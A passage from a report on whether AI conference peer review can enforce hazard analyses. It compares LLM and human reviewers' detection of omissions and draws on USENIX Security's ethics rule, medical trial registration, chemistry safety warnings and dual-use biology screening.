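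Doctors don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions from such notes about as often as other errors, which suggests that people aren't always bad at noticing what is missing. But the physicians knew what a medical note should contain, and few AI referees are that familiar with hazard analyses.

Larger language models find more omissions but can also report more that aren't real. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models checked answer keys for vocabulary questions, some with wrong answers added and some with correct answers removed. The smallest model caught 71% of the wrong answers and 10% of the missing ones. The largest model in the same family caught 86% and 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to a typical complete key. A more advanced model narrowed the gap between the two rates but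 still caught a larger share of the wrong answers than of the missing ones.

### Turning an absence into a question

Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions, having models vote and using software to search for better prompts. Most of these changes only affected how readily the checker flagged problems. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. This gave the model specific things to look for, such as a mention of the penicillin allergy, which a general question about whether anything is missing does not.

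The improvement was partial. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones, and another flagged 25% and 3%. A checker that performed as well as the first version on the hypothetical 100 AI papers, 20 of which lack a hazard analysis they need, would flag about seven of those 20 and five of the other 80. The hypothetical human referee performed similarly, flagging six and four.

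The method requires a transcript, and there is no equivalent record of the hazards a paper should discuss. A conference could write a standard list of topics for each type of work. The list for software that finds vulnerabilities might include criminal use, warning the maintainers and the number of likely attackers. A model could then search a paper for each topic, but it would not help with hazards missing from the list.

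Software may already be good enough to detect whether a paper discusses harm at all, judging by the program Liu and colleagues used on NeurIPS papers. Someone would still have to decide which of the papers without such a discussion needed one.

The main tests of AI reviewers provide little evidence about that decision. Son and colleagues used real errors and Nguyen and colleagues used planted ones, but neither set has a category for risk or ethics. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* because they delete material from AI papers, such as comparisons with rival methods and experiments that test one component at a time. They also collected real criticisms from ICLR reviews, but kept only those about methods, experiments, results and earlier literature, which would have excluded a referee's complaint that a paper ignored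 misuse.

Two findings hint at what models focus on when nobody directs them. Nguyen and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which GPT-4's reviews stressed a paper's broader implications and gave too little weight to novelty. That might make a model more likely than a human to mention society, though "broader implications" can easily mean benefits. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-mini focused more on experimental rigour and technical implementation, while human referees emphasised novelty and clear presentation. The altered papers from the University of Washington's ethics course could provide a more direct test, since instructors have already hidden the papers' discussion of ethical concerns.

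### Models in real conferences

Language models are already writing conference reviews without such a test. AAAI, another large AI conference, produced a clearly labelled AI review of every main-track submission for its 2026 meeting. Unofficial use is also common. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, that classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. The conference's rules prohibited such reviews.

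Zhu and colleagues report a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, covering about 20,000 reviews, in which a language model commented on referees' reviews instead of on the papers. 27% of the referees who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer, and readers judged them more informative. Referees also took a more active part in the later discussion with authors.

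This is a better response than the emails about CONSORT got, although the two experiments measured different things. The ICLR comments were about a review the referee had just written, so acting on them was easier than starting a new search through the paper. A similar tool could point out that a review of the vulnerability paper never mentions misuse. Longer reviews can't show whether referees would then look for a hazard analysis or just add a sentence.

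Google gave its tool to authors instead. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers before the deadlines for ICML 2026 and STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of its feedback. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Even so, many authors will do substantial work in response to a machine's criticism when there is still time to improve the paper.

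That timing might suit hazard analysis, since authors who learn of a gap before submission can still run a safety test or contact maintainers. However, Jayaram and colleagues designed the tool to find objective errors and suggest improvements, and their survey results don't cover risks to society. About a third of the ICML respondents did not rate the tool's feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

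### Authors can generate the missing section

If a conference used language models to check papers for a risk section, authors could generate a plausible paragraph on misuse in seconds. That paragraph would pass any check limited to whether the section exists, and it might also reassure a referee who would otherwise have noticed that the hazard analysis was missing.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) states that models simply given a paper and asked for its limitations often write superficial or general statements, for example about biased data. Limitations are not hazards, but a request for risks could easily produce the same sort of text, such as "Malicious actors could misuse this system", which is true of the vulnerability-finding agent and of thousands of other programs.

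A model may not judge such text strictly either. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers and told it to scrutinise weaknesses as carefully as strengths. It still gave higher scores than human referees did to the papers those referees had rated poorly.

The best defence is to ask for facts that a generic paragraph wouldn't contain. For the vulnerability agent, a conference could ask which programs the team tested it on, when they told the maintainers, and how often the safeguards failed. Authors could have a language model invent the answers, but submitting an invented disclosure date is misconduct, which they have much more reason to avoid than vagueness.

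A generated section can still be useful. If the model mentions criminals and the authors had not thought of them, the section improves the paper and may lead the authors to change what they release. The risk is that they paste it in and change nothing else.

### Do models and authors overlook the same hazards?

Using several models catches more errors than using one, but the models tend to miss the same errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview each caught between 33% and 72% of the planted errors. Together they missed 17%, but they would have missed less than 1% if their misses had been independent.

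Litvak's results show the same pattern. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. If their misses had been independent, systems with the same scores would almost certainly have caught all 100. Several were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap in what they missed. Running one model three times revealed no further errors.

None of these experiments compares models with the papers' own authors, which is what the objection is about. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* provides the nearest evidence. It reports that models usually repeat the limitations authors have already admitted, without looking for deeper ones. This resembles the fault-tree experiments, in which people shown an incomplete diagram gave too little weight to the causes it left out. The overlap between models and authors would probably be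 worse if the authors had used a model to write their risk section and the conference used the same one to check it.

Using models from different companies would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two different models made the same criticisms far more often than two human referees did. An AI review could therefore be a valuable addition to a human panel, whose members miss different things, but a second AI review would add less than a second person.

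The order of work could also matter. Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts from the transcript before checking the note, so the note's contents could not shape the list. A conference could similarly remove the authors' risk section, have a model list the hazards of the method, and then compare its list with the removed section. This would stop the model from copying the authors' list, but the lists could still match if the model and the authors had learned about risk from the same published papers.

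## Where have publication requirements worked as gates?

Computer security, medicine, chemistry and the life sciences have all tried requirements that could get a paper refused, unlike the reminders, checkers and models described so far. Computer security is the closest of these fields to AI, and its requirement was the shortest-lived. USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for its 2025 conference and optional again for 2027.

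### An ethics section in every paper

Until 2024, USENIX Security handled ethics much as NeurIPS does. When a paper raised concerns, at least two members of an ethics committee read it and joined the reviewers' discussion. Authors could otherwise leave ethics out, and most did. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) searched the papers of four leading security conferences and found ethics vocabulary in only 28% of USENIX Security's 2024 papers. The average across the four conferences was 22%.

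USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) required all authors submitting for 2025 to discuss ethics, even if they thought the subject didn't apply to their work. The discussion could be short, but authors had to argue that both the research and its publication were ethical. They got an extra page for this and for a new statement on sharing code and data. Reviewers had to evaluate the ethics of every submission, not just the flagged ones.

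*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes a message in which the programme chairs say they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) without review, 245 in the first of two submission cycles and 105 in the second. In the quoted sentence, the chairs say only that these papers broke the submission policies. Hantke and colleagues, citing the same message, add that the first-cycle rejection rate was over 20% and that missing ethics sections were the main reason.

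If the first-cycle rate was over 20%, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, which also sets limits for the second cycle. USENIX (2024) gives a baseline from the year before the rule, and NDSS (2025) gives one from another leading security conference, which did not require an ethics section.

| Conference | Submissions | Rejected for breaking rules or without review | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
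| USENIX Security 2024 | 2,276 | 100 | 4.4% |
| USENIX Security 2025, first cycle | Under 1,225 | 245 | Over 20% |
| USENIX Security 2025, second cycle | Over 1,160 | 105 | About 9% at most |
| NDSS 2025 | 1,369 | 58 | 4.2% |

At the 2024 rate, the first cycle would have had at most about 54 rejections, so the new rules probably account for about 190 of the 245. Some of those papers may have lacked the statement on code and data instead. If "main reason" means more than half of the rejections, the ethics rule alone stopped between about 120 and 190 papers.

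The submission site asked authors to attest that their paper had a clearly marked ethics section. Some of the rejected papers may well have come with that attestation, in which case the chairs caught them only by looking at the papers.

The rejection rate fell by more than half in the second cycle. More authors presumably knew about the rule by then, and it was also easier to follow and check because USENIX now required a section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references. The chairs may also have become more lenient, although they could now reject a paper for putting a good ethics discussion under another title.

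This caught absent sections far more reliably than ordinary review, which probably notices a complete lack of hazard analysis about 30% of the time. But the chairs didn't judge whether a paper needed the section, so they would have rejected a harmless proof about encryption as readily as the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent. Nobody has published how many of the rejected papers were dangerous, and the number could be small.

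There is still a case for asking everyone for an ethics statement. One person Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that the worst ethical problems come from papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". An optional statement like ICLR's could miss those papers.

### What did authors put in the section?

Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Ten were junior and ten were senior, and most of the senior researchers had chaired a conference. More than half of the 20 said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One recalled thinking about ethics more for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that experience as a baseline for new papers.

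Two junior researchers described less reflective methods, such as copying text from other papers and having a language model write the section. One senior interviewee compared strict ethics rules to strict password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Another senior researcher thought vague sections were a temporary problem that reviewers could correct with comments.

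Interviews with 20 people can't show how common copying is. But researchers who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most, and have some reason to appear conscientious. If two of ten junior researchers in such a group admit to shortcuts, the practice is probably not rare.

Reviewers had some power to improve weak sections. USENIX told authors whose papers were accepted to revise their ethics sections in response to comments from reviewers and the ethics committee. But Hantke and colleagues did not grade the sections, so their study can't show whether the average one contained a useful account of harm. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) says that ethical considerations in security research are often insufficient and suggests that authors may not know what their work could lead to. If so, requiring an ethics section would not be enough,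 because authors would also need to know what to write in it.

### The stricter rule of 2026, and its end

In 2025, USENIX did not require authors to follow the conference's ethics guidelines exactly. For 2026, it expected them to complete a stakeholder analysis or justify using another method. They had to identify everyone the research could affect and explain how the experiments and publication might affect each of them. They also had to describe their mitigations, the remaining harms, and their reasons for going ahead.

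For the vulnerability-finding agent, the stakeholders would include the tested software's maintainers, its users and the research team. The authors would think of criminals as soon as they asked how publication could affect those users. USENIX also warned authors that citing similar past work or approval from their university's ethics board would not be enough.

This is closer to a hazard analysis than anything the AI conferences require. It covers the hazard, the path to harm, mitigation and the remaining risk. It is weaker on likelihood, since USENIX only encouraged authors to justify any assumptions they made about it. USENIX also did not ask for a severity rating.

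The chairs could now reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix lacked required information, as well as if the appendix was missing or misnamed. In principle, this made the requirement a gate on content. It is unclear how often the chairs rejected papers for lacking information, and a breakdown of the 2026 rejections by reason would be the most useful single piece of evidence on whether such a gate can work.

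USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), published in July for the 2027 conference, then relaxed the requirement. Its first listed change is that the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". Reviewers still evaluate ethics, the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, and authors whose discussion is inadequate may have to expand it. The organisers expect established methods to need little analysis and want to save serious effort for new or substantial risks.

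The call gives no reason for the change, but complaints are a likely cause. One chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections over form. Half of the interviewees also complained that conferences keep changing their ethics guidelines. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions.

USENIX kept its other required appendix, in which authors say where reviewers can find their code and data or explain why they can't share them. USENIX may have kept it partly because it is easier to judge, since a reviewer can open a link and see whether the code is there.

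USENIX's ethics guidelines contained one similarly concrete requirement, that authors who find vulnerabilities should normally tell the people responsible for the software before submitting the paper. USENIX warned in 2025 that it might reject papers whose authors had not done so and had no convincing reason for waiting. In 2026 it also asked authors to state whom they had told and what happened. Complying protects the software's users as well as improving the paper.

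### When the paper goes elsewhere

Ethics committees at security conferences can recommend rejecting a paper, but the programme chairs decide. Interviewees broadly agreed that conferences need the power to reject papers on ethical grounds, although most saw it as a last resort. Researchers who haven't disclosed a vulnerability to a software company can often do so while their paper is under review, but they can't undo harm to people who took part in an experiment.

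Some conferences have published disputed papers with a statement about their ethics on the first page. Supporters told Hantke and colleagues that this makes the decision transparent and warns others. Critics said that it sets a bad precedent and that readers often see a preprint without the statement.

Rejection has a similar weakness, because authors can submit the paper to another conference. Two interviewees largely dismissed this concern, saying that papers in lesser venues have little influence and do little for a career. But a third had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another of the four later accept it. That rejection delayed publication and may have had no other effect on the authors.

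### Trial registration

Medical editors dealt with this problem by acting together. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Researchers had to enter any trial starting after 1 July 2005 in a public register before recruiting the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

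The registration rule was meant to stop researchers from hiding trials with unwelcome results or switching outcomes. Editors could check for a registration number and look up its date, and researchers who had ignored the rule could not avoid it by submitting to another leading journal.

Registrations rose almost at once. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted 13,153 trials in the largest register in May and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%. Much of the increase came from a backlog of trials already under way. Later growth is harder to attribute to the journals, because a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials.

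The new entries were often poor. A register entry should name the primary outcome, the main result the trial is designed to measure. Zarin and colleagues found this field blank in 24% of the records that companies added between May and October, and the other 76% varied greatly in how specific they were. However, the share of trials in which companies concealed the drug's name behind a vague description fell from 10% to 2%. The missing names were easy to spot, and only four companies were responsible for them.

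The weaknesses were still there three years later. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials published in 2008 in three medical specialties.

| Registration | Trials |
|---|---|
| Before the trial ended, with a clear primary outcome | 147 (46%) |
| After the trial ended | 45 (14%) |
| No clear primary outcome | 39 (12%) |
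| Both late and unclear | 3 (1%) |
| None found | 89 (28%) |

Of the 234 registered trials, 87 (37%) were registered too late or too vaguely to be useful. Of the other 147, 46 (31%) had registered outcomes that did not match those in the published paper. Some of the trials may have finished before the rule took effect, which would excuse a late or missing registration but not a mismatch.

Across medicine as a whole, trials were still often registered late. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) pooled earlier audits and estimated that about half of published trials were registered, but only about a fifth before recruitment began. Many of those trials appeared in journals outside the editors' committee, so the figures reflect the policy's limited reach as well as weak enforcement.

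Before 2005 many trials had no public record, so 147 good entries out of 323 is probably a large improvement. Mathieu and colleagues could find the 46 mismatches only because they had the register as well as the published papers. Referees rarely compare the two themselves, but even an imperfect public record lets somebody else do so later.

### Safety warnings in chemistry papers

Of these fields, chemistry has the subject matter closest to hazard analysis, because other laboratories repeat published procedures and some of those procedures can cause explosions. Yet Grabowski and Goode (2016), in *Review and analysis of safety policies of chemical journals*, found that only about 8% of more than 700 chemistry journals asked authors for safety information.

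The American Chemical Society, one of the largest publishers in the field, adopted a common policy for its journals soon afterwards. Authors must emphasise any "unexpected, new, and/or significant hazards or risks" in their work, normally in the experimental section.

The requirement that chemistry papers warn of hazards is weaker than the rules on trial registration. Editors and referees check for the warning along with everything else, and they have no registration number to look up. A paper on harmless reactions can properly omit a warning, so the editor has to know some chemistry to tell whether a missing one is a fault. The usual remedy is to ask the author to add a sentence or two, which takes little effort.

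Grabowski and Goode counted journals' instructions, not warnings in papers, so their audit can't show whether authors comply. Testing that would require comparing papers published before and after the policy. Such a study would be easier in chemistry than in AI because many chemical hazards are already known. For example, sodium azide can form an explosive compound in dichloromethane, a common solvent, so an auditor could collect papers that combine the two and count how many warn the reader. Without such a count, the policy is evidence that a large publisher can adopt a hazard requirement, but not that the requirement works.

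### Screening for dangerous biology

Life-science journals have tried to judge the danger itself. In 2003, after the anthrax letters in the United States, a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that the potential harm of publishing a paper could sometimes outweigh the benefit, and that they would then ask for changes or refuse to publish it.

Publication requirements have seldom worked as gates. In 2002, the American Society for Microbiology received about 14,000 manuscripts, specially screened roughly 300 that dealt with listed dangerous pathogens, and sent only two of those on for further review. *Biosecurity Policies at International Life Science Journals* (van Aken and Hunger, 2009) likewise found that journals flagged very few papers and almost never refused one on security grounds.

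Most journals had no procedure for screening research that others could misuse. In *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals*, Resnik, Barner and Dinse (2011) surveyed editors and received replies from 155 journals. Only 7.7% had a written policy on such research, and 5.8% had reviewed any in the previous five years.

As with ethics flags at AI conferences, the low numbers don't show that dangerous papers are rare. An editor who screens papers against a list of pathogens would notice one on anthrax but could overlook a dangerous technique demonstrated on a harmless microbe.

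The hardest test came in 2011, when two teams submitted papers describing how they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

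In December 2011, an expert board advising the US government recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers back during the debate. Supporters of full publication said health officials needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Opponents feared an accident in another laboratory or a deliberate release.

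Leaving out the details was also impractical because flu researchers around the world had a legitimate need for them, and nobody had a workable system for deciding who should get them. In March 2012, after considering revised versions of both papers and new information, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months, with their methods included.

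This gate delayed two papers for several months and led the authors to explain their work more fully. It did not keep the methods secret, and it could not have prevented the experiments, because the altered viruses already existed. The US government drew that lesson and, in the same month as the board's second vote, issued a policy requiring agencies to review such projects while they were being funded and carried out.

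### What can a gate enforce?

| | USENIX Security | Trial registration | American Chemical Society | Dual-use screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An ethics section | A public entry before the first patient | A warning of significant hazards | No fixed text; publication must not be too dangerous |
| Who checked | Chairs for presence, reviewers for content | Editors | Editors and referees | Editors, sometimes with outside experts |
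| On failure | Rejection without review | Refusal by all member journals | Usually a request for a warning | Changes, delay or, very rarely, refusal |
| Compliance | Rule-breaking fell by more than half between cycles | Entries rose 73% in five months | Not measured | Few journals had a policy |
| Quality | Mixed accounts from interviews | Many entries late or vague | Not measured | H5N1 authors added explanation; methods stayed in |

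The idea that gates are better at making authors include required material than at ensuring its quality rests mainly on two of these cases. USENIX Security and the medical editors both asked for something a checker could find in seconds, and authors complied within months, but what they supplied was often weaker than the organisers wanted. Testing the idea in chemistry would require an audit of papers, and the dual-use editors never asked for a particular section that they could count.

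The better-enforced items were plain facts, so presence is not quite the right dividing line either. Companies registering trials stopped hiding drug names, which improved the quality of their entries, but left the outcome field blank or vague. USENIX could ask when the authors had told a software company about a flaw. Gates do worst when the checker has to judge something, such as whether an outcome is specific enough or whether a virus paper is too dangerous to print.

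Two other differences probably matter as much as the wording of the rule. The medical editors moved together, so a paper that one leading journal refused under the rule would be refused by the others too. USENIX acted alone among the four leading security conferences and reversed its rule after two years. Medical researchers also had to register a trial before the first patient joined. Those who learned of the rule only when they came to publish could still write the missing text, but could no longer register on time.

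## Could conference review be a real gate for AI safety?

NeurIPS can already reject a paper on ethical grounds, but it rarely does. People debated whether conferences should use such a power before any large AI conference had rules on societal impact.

### The case for refusing papers

In 2018, computer scientists proposed that referees should make authors consider the harms of their work as rigorously as its benefits. In a later version, *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) point out that authors already predict how their research will help society. An author who leaves out the likely harms therefore misleads readers. Under the proposal, referees would reject a paper on predicting illness from social media posts if it ignored privacy and discrimination.

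This gate would be limited, because Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper that did more harm than good if it described the harm properly. The team with the vulnerability-finding agent could therefore get its paper accepted by describing frankly how criminals might use the agent. Hecht and colleagues would have employers consider a researcher's choice of projects when hiring and promoting. They are stricter about grant proposals, since they see no reason for taxpayers to fund research that is likely to hurt them.

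Hecht and colleagues reject the objection that nobody can predict how others will use a method. They argue that authors make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms are foreseeable. They cite the effect of driverless cars on jobs, which they say was obvious years in advance. As a first standard, they suggest that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. A referee could check this quickly, but this standard would miss hazards that journalists haven't written about yet.

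They also expect some authors to paste in stock text, and argue that even this would be better than saying nothing. That was reasonable in 2018, when almost no papers discussed harm. It is less convincing today because ICML supplies the stock text itself, and a bland denial may reassure a referee who would have noticed a missing section.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, are more cautious. They think impact statements could warn policymakers earlier, since regulation tends to lag behind technology. They encourage conferences to assess the statements during peer review, and they list rejection for an unsatisfactory statement as an option. But they want clear criteria and qualified assessors, and they warn that a statement that omits or understates a risk can give readers a false sense of security.

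Referees would also need a list of questions. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a 15-item sheet about existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. In one item, they ask authors to name a way their work could bring such risks closer. Authors can't answer this with just "yes", so it is harder to dodge than a question about whether they have discussed societal impact.

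The sheet would need changes before a conference could use it as a gate. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it to help authors of safety research analyse their own papers, and they say that no single answer determines whether a paper reduces existential risk. The sheet also contains little about ordinary crime. Their wider guide is more useful for the vulnerability paper, because there they recommend defensive security research that others can't easily use for attacks, and they list automated penetration testing (software that probes systems by attacking them) as work that doesn't qualify.

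### The case for educating authors

The organisers of the NeurIPS 2021 ethics review wanted "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection". Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers whose papers were rejected could use the ethics reviewers' advice in their next version. Reviewing only the likely acceptances would have turned the process into a filter, and most authors would have learned nothing from it.

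This approach is also arguably fairer, because the rules were new and the specialists often disagreed about whether a paper had a problem. Rejecting papers under a standard that specialists apply inconsistently would punish some authors for bad luck. Hecht and colleagues accept that a few papers, possibly including their own, would bear an unfair share of the burden while standards developed.

The threat of rejection can also change what authors write. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supports compulsory impact statements because they give researchers a reason to reflect, but warns that they become counterproductive if authors write them to avoid desk rejection. Some authors at USENIX Security responded to its compulsory ethics section by copying text or having a language model write it.

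Education works only if authors take part, and many at NeurIPS in 2021 apparently didn't. Bengio and colleagues count author replies to 140 of 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. Some authors may have improved their papers without replying, and those who withdrew had little reason to reply. But some ICLR authors dropped their concessions after rejection, which suggests that authors are much less likely to follow advice when acceptance no longer depends on it.

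Both sides can therefore cite evidence of how authors behave under the other's system. A conference could reduce the conflict by rejecting papers only when they omit specific facts, such as whether the authors have told software maintainers about a flaw. Reviewers would then only give advice on the quality of the reasoning. This would be fairer than rejecting papers over disputed judgements, though it would let through a paper with accurate facts and a poor analysis.

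### Authority to reject

Even a conference with perfect referees would need the authority to act on what they found. It would also have to receive the risky work, act before that work became public, and prevent authors from publishing it elsewhere.

Conferences have the authority to reject papers or require changes. In 2020, according to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. Liu and colleagues say that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, so the four may have had other weaknesses too. Ethics review had more visible consequences for those 13 papers than for the 265 flagged a year later, probably because the chairs had selected the 13 much more carefully.

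In 2022, specialists confirmed ethical issues in 31 flagged dataset papers. Luccioni and colleagues classed 25 of these as serious, but considered only four severe enough to justify recommending rejection or conditional acceptance. A missing hazard analysis could easily be classed as serious without delaying or blocking a paper.

NeurIPS (2026) still describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserves rejection for gross violations of its code. When it has rejected papers on these grounds, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. The code's one firm prohibition is on research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule probably would not apply to the vulnerability agent, since its authors built it to find flaws so that maintainers could fix them.

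### Preprints and company releases

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the main AI conferences allow authors to post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before referees have finished with it. ICLR also publishes the submissions it rejects. If the team puts its paper and code online on the day it submits, anyone can have downloaded the agent by the time a referee asks about criminals, and rejecting the paper won't remove those copies.

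This matters a great deal if a hazard analysis would have shown that the code shouldn't be released. It matters less if the conference's only aim is a better account of the danger, because authors can add that to a preprint at any time. Hecht and colleagues suggest that technology journalists could act as a second gate by asking researchers about the downsides of unreviewed work, and some of them would prefer journalists not to cover preprints at all. Press coverage may affect how much attention a tool gets, but criminals can find the tool without it.

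Conferences also review only the work that people submit. Ashurst and colleagues found that 6% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020 had only industry authors and another 32% had authors from both industry and universities. But a company chooses which results to submit. Without any referee's approval, it can release a model on its own website with its own safety report, or use the model internally and publish nothing.

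Company researchers who do submit papers may have more to lose by being frank. Prunkl and colleagues note that employers have commercial and legal reasons to play down some risks. A conference that rejected papers over their hazard analyses might therefore lose some of the company papers that most need examining.

### The next conference

Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper unchanged. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the counts from Beygelzimer and colleagues imply that a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. A paper rejected only for lacking a hazard analysis would do better than this average, because its science was good enough the first time.

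Suppose such a paper goes to three conferences in turn and its authors never add the analysis. If each conference independently catches the omission 20% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one will miss it. Raising the detection rate to 86% at all three lowers that chance to 36%. It would be lower still if the conferences tended to catch the same papers. One strict conference can do little alone, so it mattered that the medical editors adopted trial registration together.

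### Could specialists handle the flags?

To catch most missing hazard analyses, a conference could ask someone to check every paper. The best available figures for such a check come from the COBPeer study, in which novices caught 86% of the incomplete items and correctly passed 61% of the complete ones.

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. If 5% of them (1,079 papers) lacked a hazard analysis they needed, checkers as accurate as the novices would flag 928 of those papers. They would also flag 7,993 (39%) of the other 20,496. Only about one in ten of the 8,921 flags would be correct.

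| | Papers missing an analysis | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, novices' average accuracy | 1,079 | 928 | 7,993 | 10% |
| NeurIPS 2025, novices' accuracy on trial registration | 1,079 | 960 | 1,025 | 48% |
| A conference with 60,000 submissions, novices' average accuracy | 3,000 | 2,580 | 22,230 | 10% |

The 5% is an assumption. If 20% of papers lacked a needed analysis, about 36% of the flags would be right, but the number of flags would rise to roughly 10,400.

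If two specialists reviewed each flagged paper, as in 2021, 8,921 flagged papers would need 17,842 ethics reviews, or about 28 for each of the 641 ethics reviewers NeurIPS had in 2025. Under the 2026 call for ethics reviewers, each person would do at most five reviews, most of them within two weeks. At five reviews each, the 641 reviewers could cover about 1,600 papers.

The area chairs could sort through the flags first. The main track had 1,663 area chairs in 2025, so each would get about five flags. Only about one flag in ten would be correct, so an area chair who dismissed every flag without reading the paper would usually be right.

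The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how easy the question is to answer, as the second row of the table shows. If reviewers could tell whether a paper needs a hazard analysis as easily as they can check whether a trial report gives a registration number, a conference would get about 2,000 flags and need roughly 800 ethics reviewers, which is not far beyond what NeurIPS already has. To get close to those numbers, the conference would have to ask factual questions instead, such as whether the authors are releasing software that writes working attacks. Such questions would miss papers whose dangers nobody had thought to ask about.

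Growth in submissions makes all of this harder. Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at about 60,000, roughly three times the previous year's total. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, mentions a study that covered 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026. At ICLR's new size, reviewers with the average novice's accuracy would raise nearly 25,000 flags. More submissions also bring more authors who can serve as referees, but people with expertise in safety or security are harder to recruit.

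### From submission to a changed paper

Nobody currently checks every paper for a missing hazard analysis. To estimate how often ordinary review would improve a paper, suppose 1,000 submissions need a hazard analysis and don't have one.

| Step | Assumed share that passes | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the panel reports the omission | 20% | 200 |
| The area chair asks the authors to deal with it | 70% | 140 |
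| The authors add something about harm | 50% | 70 |
| What they add is a real hazard analysis | 50% | 35 |

The 20% is the midpoint of the earlier estimate that a panel catches 10% to 30% of omissions. The 70% is a guess that allows for area chairs ignoring a concern raised by only one referee. The third figure has better support, because medical trial authors fixed about half of the items that referees queried, and about half of the resubmitted ICLR papers showed some change related to the flag. Nobody has measured the last step, so its 50% is also a guess.

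On these assumptions, 3.5% of the papers end up with the analysis they needed. Of the 965 papers that drop out, 800 do so at the detection step. The final share would be about 2% with a detection rate of 10%, and about 5% with a rate of 30%.

Better detection alone would not be enough. If panels caught every omission and nothing else changed, only 175 of the 1,000 papers would end up with a real analysis. If detection stayed at 20% and the other three steps worked perfectly, 200 would. The later steps together therefore lose about the same proportion of papers as detection does, so a conference with an excellent detection tool would still need someone to insist on changes and check them.

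Requiring an adequate hazard analysis for acceptance would improve the last two steps, at least for papers that stayed at the conference, but it would not affect the 800 papers that no referee reported. The calculation also excludes any harm done between the preprint and the revised version.

### Reviewing the plan instead of the paper

Several other people could ask for a hazard analysis, most of them before a conference referee gets the chance.

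| Who asks | When | What they can withhold | Work they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder | Before the project starts | The grant | Projects that don't need the grant, including most company work |
| A conference that reviews plans | Before or during the experiments | Permission to submit the paper | Work not meant for a conference |
| A later conference told of an earlier flag | At resubmission | Acceptance | Papers that nobody flagged |
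| Outside assessors in a company | While the company develops and uses its models | Their endorsement | Work at other companies and at universities |

Stanford University has tried the first option. Its Ethics and Society Review requires AI researchers who apply for funding to identify risks to society and explain how their research design will reduce them (Srikumar, 2022, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*). *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues that conference requirements take effect only at the end of a project, when researchers have already settled on their data, models and methods. A condition on funding also reaches every applicant, including those who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion.

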